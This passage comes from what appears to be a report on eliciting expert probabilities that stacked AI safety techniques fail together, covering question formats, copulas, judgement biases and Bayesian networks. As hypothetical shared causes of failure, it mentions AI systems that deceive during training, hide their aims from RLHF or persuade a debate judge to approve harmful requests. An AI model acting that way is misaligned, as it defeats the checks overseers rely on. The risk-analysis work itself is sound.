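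Verbal labels spare the expert these numbers. The organisers ask "How strongly does the failure of A affect the chance that B fails?" and offer a short list of answers. Analysts of human error have used such a list since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann introduced the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Each label stands for a constant K, and the conversion is:

P(B fails, given that A fails) = (1 + K × P(B)) ÷ (K + 1)

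| Label | K | Chance that B fails, given that A fails | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| High | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 6 | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| Low | 19 | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Zero dependence | infinite | 0.2 | 0.04 |

People like verbal scales, and Werner and colleagues report that these scales have done well in experiments on accuracy and coherence. But the joint failure probability depends heavily on constants that Swain and Guttmann chose for mistakes by human operators. If B's failure probability were 0.001 instead of 0.2, "low" dependence would raise it to 0.051 once A had failed, a fiftyfold increase. An alignment researcher who picked "low" might have meant something much milder. The list also has no label for techniques that tend to fail in different situations, the combinations a developer most wants to find.

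### Questions that need a continuous quantity

Two further forms work only for things that vary by degree. To use them for A and B, the organisers could measure the share of harmful requests that each technique lets through in each of many deployments, and count a technique as failing in the fifth of its deployments where that share is highest. Each technique would then still fail with probability 0.2.

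A concordance question compares two cases: "Choose two deployments at random. A let through a larger share of harmful requests in the first than in the second. What is the probability that B did too?" An answer of 0.5 means no relationship. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) shows that doubling the answer and subtracting 1 gives Kendall's tau, a correlation based on the order of the values instead of their size. For example, an answer of 2/3 gives a tau of 1/3.

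Converting the expert's tau into a joint failure probability requires an assumption about the shape of the dependence, which statisticians express with a function called a copula. With the normal copula, the usual choice, a tau of 1/3 gives a joint failure probability of about 0.087. Two common alternatives, the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, give 0.067 and 0.102 for the same tau. The choice of copula matters far more for rare failures. If failure meant the worst 1 per cent of deployments instead of the worst fifth, the same answer from the expert would give a joint probability of about 0.0002 with the Clayton copula and about 0.004 with the Gumbel, roughly twenty times as much.

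Concordance questions don't work for plain yes/no events because two deployments often have the same result. If A has a failure probability of 0.2, its result would be the same in both deployments in 68 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. The questions may also be less useful for one-time events such as extinctions, as Clemen and Reilly suggest. In their example, an endangered species of tree frog has a single surviving population, so an expert relating its size to temperature has to imagine two separate populations in two hypothetical environments. The first deployment of a superhuman AI system would raise the same difficulty.

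The other form asks for a conditional quantile: "In one deployment, A let through a larger share of harmful requests than in 90 per cent of its deployments. At what percentile would you expect B to be?" The answer is 50 if A and B are unrelated and 90 if the relationship is perfect. The analyst finds Spearman's rank correlation, another measure based on order, by dividing the distance of the expert's answer from 50 by the distance of A's percentile from 50. An answer of 70 gives 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, which corresponds to a joint failure probability of about 0.089 under the normal copula. The expert has to understand percentiles and regression towards the mean (the tendency for an extreme value of one quantity to go with a less extreme value of the other), but many people just repeat the 90.

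When analysts ask experts about correlation, they also need to specify whether they mean correlation in how badly the techniques do or in whether they fail. Under the normal copula, a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying quantities corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.29 between the yes/no failures. Putting 0.5 into the formula for yes/no events would give a joint probability of 0.12 instead of 0.087.

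Alignment failures are usually defined as yes/no events, so conditional questions seem like the natural first choice. Clemen and Reilly argue for using correlations, but they accept that conditional questions may be simpler when each variable has only a few possible outcomes. Their example is a nuclear reactor whose subsystems may fail before the containment vessel does.

### Checking that the answers fit together

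An expert who answers more than one question about the same pair can contradict themselves, and the analyst can catch this with simple arithmetic. There are two ways to get a joint probability from conditional answers, and they have to agree:

P(D fails, given that E fails) × P(E fails) = P(E fails, given that D fails) × P(D fails)

Suppose D fails with probability 0.1 and E with probability 0.4. An expert says that E fails in 60 per cent of the cases where D fails, which makes the joint probability 0.06. The same expert then says that D fails in 30 per cent of the cases where E fails, which makes the joint probability 0.12. This is impossible, because D and E can't fail together more often than D fails. The second answer would have to be 15 per cent to match the first.

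A table makes such mistakes easier to see:

| | E fails | E holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D fails | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| D holds | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |

Once the totals are fixed, any one of the four inner cells determines the other three. The expert can also calculate other probabilities from the table, such as the 38 per cent chance that E fails when D holds (0.34 ÷ 0.90), and revise the answer if one seems wrong. Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, found that giving people a joint probability table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers.

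Moskowitz and Sarin also argue that organisers need to ask only for marginal probabilities and for conditional probabilities with a single condition, because these leave little room for the other probabilities to vary. This would save much work, but it is risky when estimating joint failure. In the earlier example, where every pair of the three techniques was independent, the probability that all three failed could still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.04. That range may be harmless in a business forecast, but it is very wide for a developer who needs to know whether all three will fail together.

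With three or more techniques, an expert's answers can each be possible but impossible together. Suppose techniques A, B and C each fail in 20 cases out of 100, and A and C each fail in 18 of the 20 cases where B fails. A and C must then fail together in at least 16 cases. If the expert also says that A and C are independent, which would mean they fail together in only 4 cases, at least one of the answers is wrong. Clemen and Reilly found the same problem in a model of an airline's profits. They tried every combination of raising each of four assessed correlations by 0.25, lowering it by 0.25 or leaving it unchanged, and 5 of the 81 resulting sets were impossible for any set of variables.

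An analyst can correct inconsistent answers afterwards, but experts may lose confidence in results that no longer match what they said. *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) proposes a method that avoids corrections. Before each question, the organisers calculate the range of possible answers and explain to the expert what the two ends mean. They also never ask about more than one condition at once. In the example above, they would have told the expert that D can fail in at most 25 per cent of the cases where E fails, which would have ruled out the answer of 30 per cent. However, Werner and colleagues point out that a restricted range can make a question feel less natural.

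None of these checks tests accuracy. Someone who multiplies the marginal probabilities for every pair and every larger group will pass all the checks, even if the techniques share an obvious cause of failure.

### Experiments comparing the forms

The best-known comparison of question forms is *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000), which tested six of them in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were business students with some basic statistical training, who judged relationships such as those between height and weight, between different shares, and between shares and stock market indices. Stating a correlation directly was the most accurate method, though many statisticians would have expected it to do worst. It was not prone to inconsistent answers, and the participants found it less difficult than the alternatives.

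Of the six forms of question, asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for coherence. Asking for joint probabilities was the least accurate, and the answers quite often implied correlations outside the possible range. Concordance questions were reasonably accurate and rarely produced incoherent answers. Training in a form of question and experience with the quantities both improved people's answers somewhat. Averaging one person's answers to several forms could also help.

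An earlier, smaller study found hardly any difference in accuracy between question forms. In 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 students at Babson College about three pairs of financial returns, using a direct correlation question, a concordance question and a conditional quantile question. The true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. After conversion to a common scale, the average error was 0.24 or 0.25 for every form. With all three forms, the students underestimated the two strong correlations, putting the one of 0.95 at about 0.8. They rated the direct question somewhat easier, unsurprisingly, since they had all met correlations before. Clemen and Reilly declined to call any form superior.

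An error of 0.25 in the correlation between A's and B's failures would change the joint probability by 0.04, which is as large as the estimate that assumes independence. Clemen and Reilly found errors of this size less worrying in the airline model, where half of the altered sets of correlations left expected profit within 7 per cent of the original figure. But a joint failure probability depends much more directly on the correlation than an airline's average profit does.

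Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, compared ways of eliciting covariance, which becomes correlation when rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The experts judged pairs of quantities, such as the life expectancy of men and women in the same country, or the height and weight of male students. In one method, they imagined knowing the first quantity exactly and gave a low, middle and high value for the second. In another, they said how much their uncertainty about one quantity would shrink if they learned the other. Werner and colleagues report that the first method was the most accurate and that only the second produced incoherent answers. The second also often led people to report a negative relationship or none where the data showed a positive one. But the same review also lists the experiment among those that favoured asking for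 a correlation directly, so it is weak evidence for preferring any one method.

A test with 14 experts on air pollution in Alabama was also inconclusive. The organisers divided them into two groups, one answering with correlations and the other with conditional probabilities. The three most accurate experts had all given correlations, but conditional probabilities were more accurate on average. The groups had also worked on different versions of the model, which may explain part of the difference. Reviewers sometimes disagree even about what an experiment found. Clemen and Reilly cite work by Gokhale and Press from 1982 as showing that people with statistical training can estimate a correlation reasonably well from a scatterplot, while Werner and colleagues cite it as showing that even trained statisticians struggle to do so.

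Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles suggest that the results conflict because the participants differed in statistical training and the relationships differed in difficulty. Asking people directly for a correlation worked well when they judged simple, familiar things. Weather forecasters also learn to judge correlations accurately, but they get frequent feedback, whereas alignment researchers have had none on how often techniques fail together in a catastrophe.

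The ranking also may not carry over to yes/no failures. Clemen and Reilly measured accuracy by converting every answer to a correlation, so the direct question was the only one whose answers needed no conversion. An analyst who wants a joint failure probability can put joint and conditional answers straight into the calculation, but rank correlations first need a copula, and with rare failures the choice of copula can change the result twentyfold. None of these experiments shows how well people judge dependence between rare events that have never happened.

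The most practical advice comes from Clemen and Reilly, who recommend using several forms of the question together. An organiser could ask how often B fails when A has failed, and then show the expert what the answer implies. If each technique has a 20 per cent chance of failing and the answer is 0.5, both fail in 10 cases out of 100, their failures have a correlation of 0.375, and B fails in only 12.5 per cent of the cases where A works. An expert who finds one of these figures absurd can revise their first answer before the analyst uses it.

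### How the number of questions grows

Asking this carefully takes many more questions as the number of techniques grows. If the organisers ask for every marginal probability and ask about each pair in both directions as a check, the number of questions is the square of the number of techniques. Two techniques need 4 questions, seven need 49 and ten need 100. The cybersecurity project described earlier asked its experts for four figures per quantity. At that rate, seven techniques would require 196 figures from each expert, not counting any for three techniques failing together.

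The questions also get harder as they involve more techniques. Seven techniques form 35 groups of three, and each group needs a question such as "Suppose you learn that A and B have both failed. What is the probability that C has failed too?" Werner and colleagues report that experts became increasingly uneasy as organisers added conditions. Werner and colleagues also distinguish two burdens on the expert, the amount of information and its complexity, and reducing one can increase the other. For example, the chain of seven probabilities for a fixed stack needs only seven questions, but the last one has six conditions.

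Asking about causes can reduce both burdens. In a 2004 experiment by Zagorecki and Druzdzel, participants used a simulation to learn how three causes affected whether an unknown type of rock showed anti-gravity, and then estimated the probabilities. Their estimates were most accurate when they considered one cause at a time, with the other listed causes absent but unlisted causes still possible, and least accurate when they gave a conditional probability for each combination of causes. The equivalent question for technique A would be "What is the probability that A fails if early deception is present and none of the other six failure modes is?" Seven such questions, and one about unlisted causes, would replace questions about all 128 combinations of Dung and Mai's failure modes. This reduction depends on assuming that each failure mode acts separately. That assumption would be wrong if, for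 instance, a deceptive system did no damage until its work became too hard for people to evaluate.

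## Systematic errors in judging dependence

An expert can pass every consistency check and still give a joint failure probability that is far too high or too low. People who judge dependence tend to make the same mistakes in the same direction, so adding more experts does not necessarily cancel them out. Psychologists know less about these errors than about errors in judging single quantities. Werner and colleagues list eight, four of which affect conditional probabilities. Their list leaves out distortions that come from an expert's own interests, because these work the same way for any kind of estimate.

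### Reversing a conditional probability

The best-known example is Eddy (1982), *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, which studied how physicians interpret mammograms. As the Association for Psychological Science recounts, Eddy told physicians that 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, and that 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it test positive. He then asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. About 95 out of 100 physicians said around 75 per cent. But out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so the right answer is just under 8 per cent. The physicians seem to have given something close to the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is the reverse of what they were asked.

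This mistake would not matter for A and B, because each fails with probability 0.2 and the two conditional probabilities are therefore equal. It matters when the marginal probabilities differ. In the earlier example of D and E, which fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, E fails in 60 per cent of D's failures, and D fails in 15 per cent of E's. Suppose the organisers ask for the second figure and the expert gives the first. The implied joint probability is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which the analyst can reject as impossible because it exceeds D's failure probability of 0.1. The opposite swap implies 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015, which is a quarter of the correct 0.06 but still a possible value. Unless the organisers ask for both conditional probabilities, they will miss this second error, which understates joint failure.

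Reversals can also hide a shared cause. Suppose a condition has a probability of only 0.01 but makes A fail 80 per cent of the time. If A's overall failure probability is 0.2, the condition is present in 4 per cent of A's failures (0.008 out of 0.2). An expert asked how likely A is to fail under the condition might reason that few of A's failures involve it and answer 0.04 instead of 0.8, which nearly removes the shared cause from the estimate. This may be the most damaging reversal for large stacks of techniques, because a rare condition that makes every technique fail can account for most of the joint failure probability.

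Werner and colleagues give several explanations for the confusion. People may start from whichever group is easier to picture, and "people with the disease" is easier to picture than "people with a positive test", who might have any of several diseases. Likewise, an alignment researcher can probably picture deceptive systems more easily than systems on which RLHF has failed. The order of events can add to the confusion, because a doctor sees the test result first even though the disease came before it, and some people interpret "given that" as a statement about causes.

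The usual remedy is to replace percentages with counts. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer put a similar mammogram question to German doctors. According to lecture material from UC San Diego, eight of the 24 who answered said 90 per cent, eight said between 50 and 80 per cent, and eight said 10 per cent or less. Pannell Discussions' *Reasoning with probabilities* (2011) describes how Gigerenzer then reworded the question. Out of 1,000 women, 8 have cancer, and 7 of those test positive. Of the other 992, 70 test positive. This wording makes it fairly easy to see that 7 of the 77 positive tests, or 9 per cent, come from women with cancer. An organiser could ask about D and E in the same way: "Out of 100 situations, E fails in 40. In how many of those 40 does D fail as well?"

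### Causes, predictions and new evidence

People also tend to give a higher conditional probability when the question runs from a cause to its effect. Werner and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked which is more probable: that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are the same, and 75 participants said so. But 69 chose the first, which runs from cause to effect, and only 21 chose the second.

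Suppose A is a training method, B is a check that the developer runs afterwards, and each has a marginal failure probability of 0.2. Because the marginals are equal, the probability that B fails given that A has failed must equal the probability that A fails given that B has, as in the eye-colour experiment. An expert can easily imagine how a flaw left by A would defeat B, and might say that B fails in 60 per cent of the cases where A has failed. Reasoning from B's failure back to A's is harder, and the same expert might say that A fails in 40 per cent of the cases where B has. These answers imply joint probabilities of 0.12 and 0.08, and an organiser who asks only in the causal direction will get the higher one. The size of the effect is uncertain. Nearly half the participants in the eye-colour experiment answered correctly, and Werner and colleagues point out that some of the others may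 have misunderstood the wording.

The review suggests keeping experts from relying on a single scenario, prompting them for alternatives, and recruiting people with different backgrounds. These remedies are sensible, but the review gives no figures on how much they improve judgements of dependence. To prompt for alternatives, an organiser might ask the expert to describe one way A could fail while B still catches the problem.

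A related error is allowing too little for regression towards the mean. If the correlation between men's height and weight is 0.5, a man whose weight is one standard deviation above average should be predicted to be half a standard deviation above average in height. People usually predict closer to a full standard deviation, because they carry his position on one scale over to the other without adjusting for the imperfect correlation. This error raises estimates of joint failure. In the earlier conditional quantile question, an answer of 70 implied a joint failure probability of about 0.089. Under the same normal copula, an answer of 80 raises it to about 0.123, and repeating the question's 90 raises it to 0.2.

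In the recommended correction, the expert first describes a typical case and how much cases vary, then judges the particular case, and finally moves that judgement back towards the typical one. For safeguards already in use, organisers could use data to provide the typical case and the variation. For future systems, the expert has to imagine the typical case as well, which makes the correction much weaker.

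In other experiments, people changed their minds too little in response to evidence. In 1970 DuCharme asked participants to judge a person's gender from their height. They underestimated how many of the tall people were men, giving height too little weight. An expert who underreacts in the same way on learning that A has failed might raise B's failure probability from 0.2 only to 0.3 when the evidence justifies 0.5. If A's failure probability is also 0.2, the joint failure estimate would be 0.06 instead of 0.1.

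This caution looks like the opposite of the physicians' error with mammograms, where they gave the new evidence far too much weight. Werner and colleagues note that excessive caution appears at least when the question is framed in certain ways. An analyst therefore can't assume that experts generally overreact or underreact to new evidence, and has no standard correction to apply to their answers.

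It may help to judge the odds before the evidence and the strength of the evidence separately. Before the expert hears anything about A, the odds that B fails are 1 to 4. Suppose the expert thinks A is four times as likely to fail when B fails as when B holds. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 4, so the probability that B fails given that A fails is 0.5, and the joint failure probability is 0.1. The expert still has to judge the factor of four, but the analyst does the arithmetic.

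### Judging two failures together

Two events can never be more probable together than either is alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Their most famous example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

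Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most of the internists ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they made this error 91 per cent of the time on average. Of the 62 who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had assumed that the patient could have other symptoms, so they had not misread the question as being about patients with only one symptom.

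The experiment closest to a joint failure question took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, even though the invasion and the suspension together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

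An alignment question can easily have the same effect. "The system learns to hide its aims during RLHF and then talks the judge of a debate into approving a harmful request" is a better story than "the judge approves a harmful request". Experts who know that A and B each fail with probability 0.2 are unlikely to put their joint failure above 0.2. But they may still overestimate it, because the conjunction fallacy is only the most visible result of a wider tendency to overrate events that fit a good story. An expert whose evidence supports 0.05 could say 0.15, which is three times too high but consistent with the individual probabilities.

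The error depends partly on whether people see a connection between the events. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29 per cent. Experts are therefore probably more prone to this error when techniques have an obvious common weakness than when they seem to have nothing in common.

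Tversky and Kahneman also used the health survey to test remedies. Students estimated how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many had had one and were over 55. In some versions, students first estimated how many were over 55, and in some they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages.

| Version of the question | Share who put the joint event higher |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
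| Percentages, estimating the number over 55 first | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, estimating the number over 55 first | 11% |

Organisers can copy the last version directly by asking the expert in how many of 100 situations A fails, then in how many B fails, and only then in how many both fail. Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Tversky and Kahneman think counting makes it easier to see that one group lies inside another, while critics think counts remove the ambiguity of the word "probability". The experiment measured whether the answers were possible, not whether they were accurate.

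It can be harder to detect when an expert gives a conditional probability instead of a joint one. If an expert believes that A and B each fail with probability 0.2, independently of each other, the joint probability is 0.04, but the expert would answer 0.2. Because 0.2 is also the highest joint probability possible, the answer passes the analyst's check, and the analyst wrongly records that the expert believes A and B always fail together.

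Tversky and Kahneman found that this misreading does not fully explain the conjunction fallacy. Students who had committed the fallacy in the health survey gave an average of 45 per cent for the joint event. Another group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59 per cent. If the first group had been answering the conditional question, the two averages should have been about the same. Tversky and Kahneman suggest instead that people start from the conditional probability and don't lower it enough. To guard against both problems, an organiser could ask for the conditional probability first, write it down, and then ask for the joint probability separately.

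Even people who respect the rule that a joint event can't be more probable than either of its parts tend to overestimate the probability of joint events. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1973 study by Bar-Hillel and several others in which people gave joint events a higher probability than their own marginal and conditional estimates implied. An expert who says that A has a 0.2 probability of failing, and that B fails in half of those cases, implies a joint probability of 0.1, but might well give a higher figure if asked for the joint probability directly.

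Conversely, people tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in many ways. If each of seven failure modes has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 0.52. An expert who anchors on 0.1 will give a much lower figure. The same expert could therefore overestimate joint failure when asked about it directly and underestimate it when asked about its causes.

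### Judging association from cases

Experts sometimes have cases to learn from, such as attacks on today's chatbots. In each case, both safeguards fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. All four kinds of case matter for judging whether the failures are related, but people give too much weight to cases where both fail. Psychologists call this the cell A strategy, because those cases usually go in the top left cell of a two-by-two table, labeled A. Smedslund observed it in 1963 among medical staff who saw records of whether patients had a symptom and whether they had a disease, and then judged how closely the two were related.

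If safeguards A and B each fail in 20 cases out of 100, and do so independently, both fail in 4. Someone who looks only at those 4 cases could easily conclude that B tends to fail when A does, although A fails alone in the other 16. Incident reporting may make this worse, because a harmful answer that gets past both safeguards may cause a scandal, whereas one that B stops may never be reported. Both effects raise the estimate of dependence.

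The strategy can be reasonable. Werner and colleagues describe an explanation based on rarity, in which seeing two rare events together is surprising and therefore informative, while seeing neither is expected. The proposed remedy is to make such assumptions explicit. The joint probability table described earlier would also help, particularly if the organisers point out the cases where A fails and B holds.

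People can also see a relationship where the data contain none. In 1969 Chapman and Chapman found that experts in psychodiagnostics, the assessment of personality, reported links between symptoms and personality characteristics that did not exist. Other researchers have since found such illusory correlations in many settings, including stereotypes about social groups. One cause is that cases that fit the expected pattern come to mind more easily. Another is a mistaken belief about how one thing causes the other.

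Illusory correlation can lead experts to overestimate or underestimate dependence, depending on what they already believe. Many may expect RLHF and RLAIF to fail together, since both train a model on similar kinds of judgement, and may then remember the cases that confirm this. But a researcher who has read Dung and Mai's recommendation of debate and representation engineering might see the two techniques as more complementary than they are. Because illusory correlations are systematic, experts who have read the same papers may share them, and averaging their answers would not remove the error. Werner and colleagues suggest training experts in probability and giving them counterexamples and, where they exist, relevant statistics.

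### Counting the same evidence several times

Experts also have to judge how far their sources of information depend on one another. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested this kind of judgment by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced a rough estimate. Participants saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries. In one condition, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D, one each. In the other, each intermediary reported the average of its computer's estimate and A's, so A influenced all four numbers.

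A participant who understood this could work backwards from each report to the estimate behind it and then average the four estimates. Averaging the four reports directly would give computer A 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25. In one round, where the true number was 4,698, working backwards gave 4,810 and averaging the reports gave 3,209.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it completely). The median score was 0.68 when the reports overlapped and 0.05 when they did not. Tripling the stakes barely changed the result, and participants did not improve over ten rounds. In a statistical model with two types of participant, about one in six corrected almost perfectly, while the rest largely ignored the overlap.

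This experiment is about sources of information, so it applies most clearly to the experts' own evidence and does not directly show that people underestimate how often two safeguards fail together. Suppose an expert starts with a failure probability of 0.2 for A, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads a report that doubles the odds, raising the probability to 0.33. If two more reports describe the same experiment and the expert treats them as new evidence, the odds double twice more and the probability rises to 0.67. If the experiment had been reassuring, the same error would lower the estimate just as strongly. A group discussion can have the same effect if three experts independently mention one well-known paper.

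Experts may make a similar error when judging techniques. An expert who knows that A and B share a cause of failure, but treats their failures as independent when combining the probabilities, will arrive at 0.04. This would be a natural extension of Enke and Zimmermann's finding, but their experiment does not test it.

With a simpler set of reports, the median score fell to 0, so the typical participant could make the correction. Organisers could similarly simplify the task for experts by giving them a short list of the independent experiments on each technique, with all the papers that rely on each experiment grouped under it.

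### Dividing failure into causes

Asking about causes one at a time avoids many difficult questions about combinations, but the answers then depend on how the list of causes is drawn up. Engineers often organise such lists as fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were quite insensitive to missing branches and did not allow enough for failures outside the tree.

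This lowers the estimate of joint failure. Dung and Mai's table has seven failure modes, and an expert who works through them one by one may leave very little probability for unlisted ones. Suppose the seven listed modes contribute 0.05 to the joint failure probability of A and B, and unlisted modes contribute another 0.05. An expert who allows only 0.01 for the unlisted modes gives 0.06 instead of 0.1. Adding a line marked "anything else" doesn't help if experts routinely fill it with a very small number.

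Dividing a branch into smaller ones has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Tversky and Kahneman found a similar effect when they asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and asked others how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. The typical estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word in the first group also belongs to the second. The more specific description helps people think of examples, so their total estimate can grow as the description gets more detailed.

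In an earlier example, A and B had a common failure mode with a probability of 0.15, under which each failed 80 per cent of the time, and their joint failure probability was about 0.104. Suppose the organisers instead split this mode into three, such as deception during training, during testing and after release, and the expert gives each a probability of 0.08, for a total of 0.24. If A and B still each fail 80 per cent of the time under each of the three modes and 20 per cent of the time overall, their joint failure probability rises by about half, to about 0.154, even though the expert has learned nothing new about AI systems.

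Adding detail to the tree does not reliably fix this, because *Fault trees* found that extra detail had only small effects on people's perceptions. Organisers could ask some experts about the whole category and others about its parts, to see how much the estimate depends on how the category is divided. They could also have experts suggest their own failure modes before seeing any list, though neither step can reveal a cause that nobody has thought of.

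### How far the findings apply to alignment experts

Most of these experiments asked students about everyday matters, and alignment researchers know far more about probability. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that such knowledge helps only when the relevant comparison is easy to see. When participants ranked the two statements about Linda among eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science committed the fallacy, compared with 89 per cent of undergraduates without statistical training. When participants rated only the two statements, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed it, compared with 82 per cent of undergraduates.

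Alignment researchers who see the marginal and joint probabilities side by side will probably avoid impossible answers, such as a joint probability higher than one of the marginals. They may do no better than students if the questions are asked hours apart or answered by different experts. Pointing out errors afterwards also seems worthwhile. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians their mistakes, they did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

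There are two reasons not to read too much into the percentages. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and they say their results do not show how common such errors generally are. The forecasters in Istanbul dealt with improbable events, but these had familiar causes and a long history.

Good stories, memorable joint failures and finely divided causes raise experts' estimates of the joint probability, while cautious updating and overlooked causes lower them. Nobody knows which of these errors would dominate in a panel of alignment experts, so an analyst cannot simply scale the result up or down. The analyst can look for a problem by asking half the panel for the joint probability of A and B and the other half for the conditional probability. If the first half's answers average 0.15 and the second half's imply 0.08, the form of the question may be affecting the result.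 But with so few qualified people, each half might contain only three or four experts, and a gap of that size could also be ordinary disagreement.

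## Building a joint distribution from shared causes

An analyst can avoid asking experts about every combination of failures by asking how probable each shared cause is and how often each technique fails when that cause is present, then calculating the joint probability. Werner and colleagues call these causes auxiliary variables. Analysts choose causes whose uncertainty is easier to quantify, ideally ones that are independent of each other. The calculation then gives the dependence between the techniques.

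A Bayesian network requires a list of named causes. The beta-factor model from nuclear safety needs only the share of failures that have a common cause, and a copula needs no information about causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes Bayesian networks and copulas among the tools for modelling AI risks.

### A Bayesian network for three techniques

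A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, in which arrows show direct influences between variables, and a table of probabilities for each variable. Suppose a developer combines A and B with a third technique, C, which also has a marginal failure probability of 0.2. The experts name two shared causes, early deception and a capability jump. All the numbers in this example are hypothetical.

```
   Early deception          Capability jump
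     |         \              /         |
     v          v            v          v
     B                 A                C
```

The arrows follow a pattern in Dung and Mai's table. Technique A, like RLHF, is prone to both deception and capability jumps. Technique B, like representation engineering, is prone only to deception, and technique C, like debate, only to capability jumps. No arrow runs from one technique to another, so once the analyst knows whether the system is deceptive, learning that A failed doesn't change the probability that B fails.

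The experts answer ten questions. They put the probability of early deception at 0.2 and that of a capability jump at 0.25. They then say how often A fails in each of four situations, how often B fails with and without deception, and how often C fails with and without a jump. The analyst does the rest:

| | Neither cause | Deception only | Jump only | Both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the situation | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
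| A fails | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| B fails | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Situation arises, A and B fail | 0.003 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Situation arises, all three fail | 0.0003 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 | 0.0135 |

The top row comes from multiplying the probabilities of the causes, so deception without a jump has probability 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. Multiplying down each column gives the last two rows. Adding across those rows gives a probability of 0.08 that A and B both fail and 0.021 that all three fail. If the failures were independent, these probabilities would be 0.04 and 0.008. Both causes are present in only 5% of situations, but those situations account for about two-thirds of the cases in which all three fail.

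The analyst can also reason backwards from a failure to its cause. A fails with probability 0.2, and the system is deceptive in 60 per cent of those failures, so learning that A has failed raises the probability of deception from 0.2 to 0.6. B's chance of failing then becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The analyst can show the experts this figure and ask whether it looks right.

Ten questions is more than the seven numbers that a full joint distribution over three techniques requires, but each question concerns one technique and a stated condition, so a specialist in debate can answer for debate alone. For larger stacks, this approach also requires fewer numbers. If seven techniques each depended on both causes, the experts would give 30 numbers instead of the 127 required for a full joint distribution.

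Each additional cause doubles the number of situations in a technique's table. An analyst can shorten the table by assuming that the causes act separately (noisy-OR). A then survives both causes together only if it survives each of them, so the analyst can calculate its chance of failing under both from the other three figures, as 1 − (0.5 × 0.75) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.61. The experts in the example said 0.9, because they thought a sudden jump would make a deceptive system much harder to catch. Using 0.61 instead lowers the probability that all three techniques fail from 0.021 to 0.016.

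Links between the causes can matter more than any of the entries for the techniques. Suppose a jump makes deception more likely, so that deception has probability 0.5 after a jump and 0.1 otherwise. Its overall probability is still 0.2, and A's marginal failure probability rises only from 0.2 to 0.215. But the two causes now occur together in 12.5% of situations instead of 5%, and the probability that all three techniques fail nearly doubles, to 0.038. Including the link requires one more question, and an analyst who checked only the marginal probabilities would hardly notice if it were missing.

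### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers have had to estimate joint failures for decades, often without knowing every cause. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) recommends modelling known mechanisms explicitly wherever possible. At the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, for example, analysts found that steam could disable all three trains of a backup water system, and they modelled that mechanism separately. Common-cause models cover the remaining shared causes.

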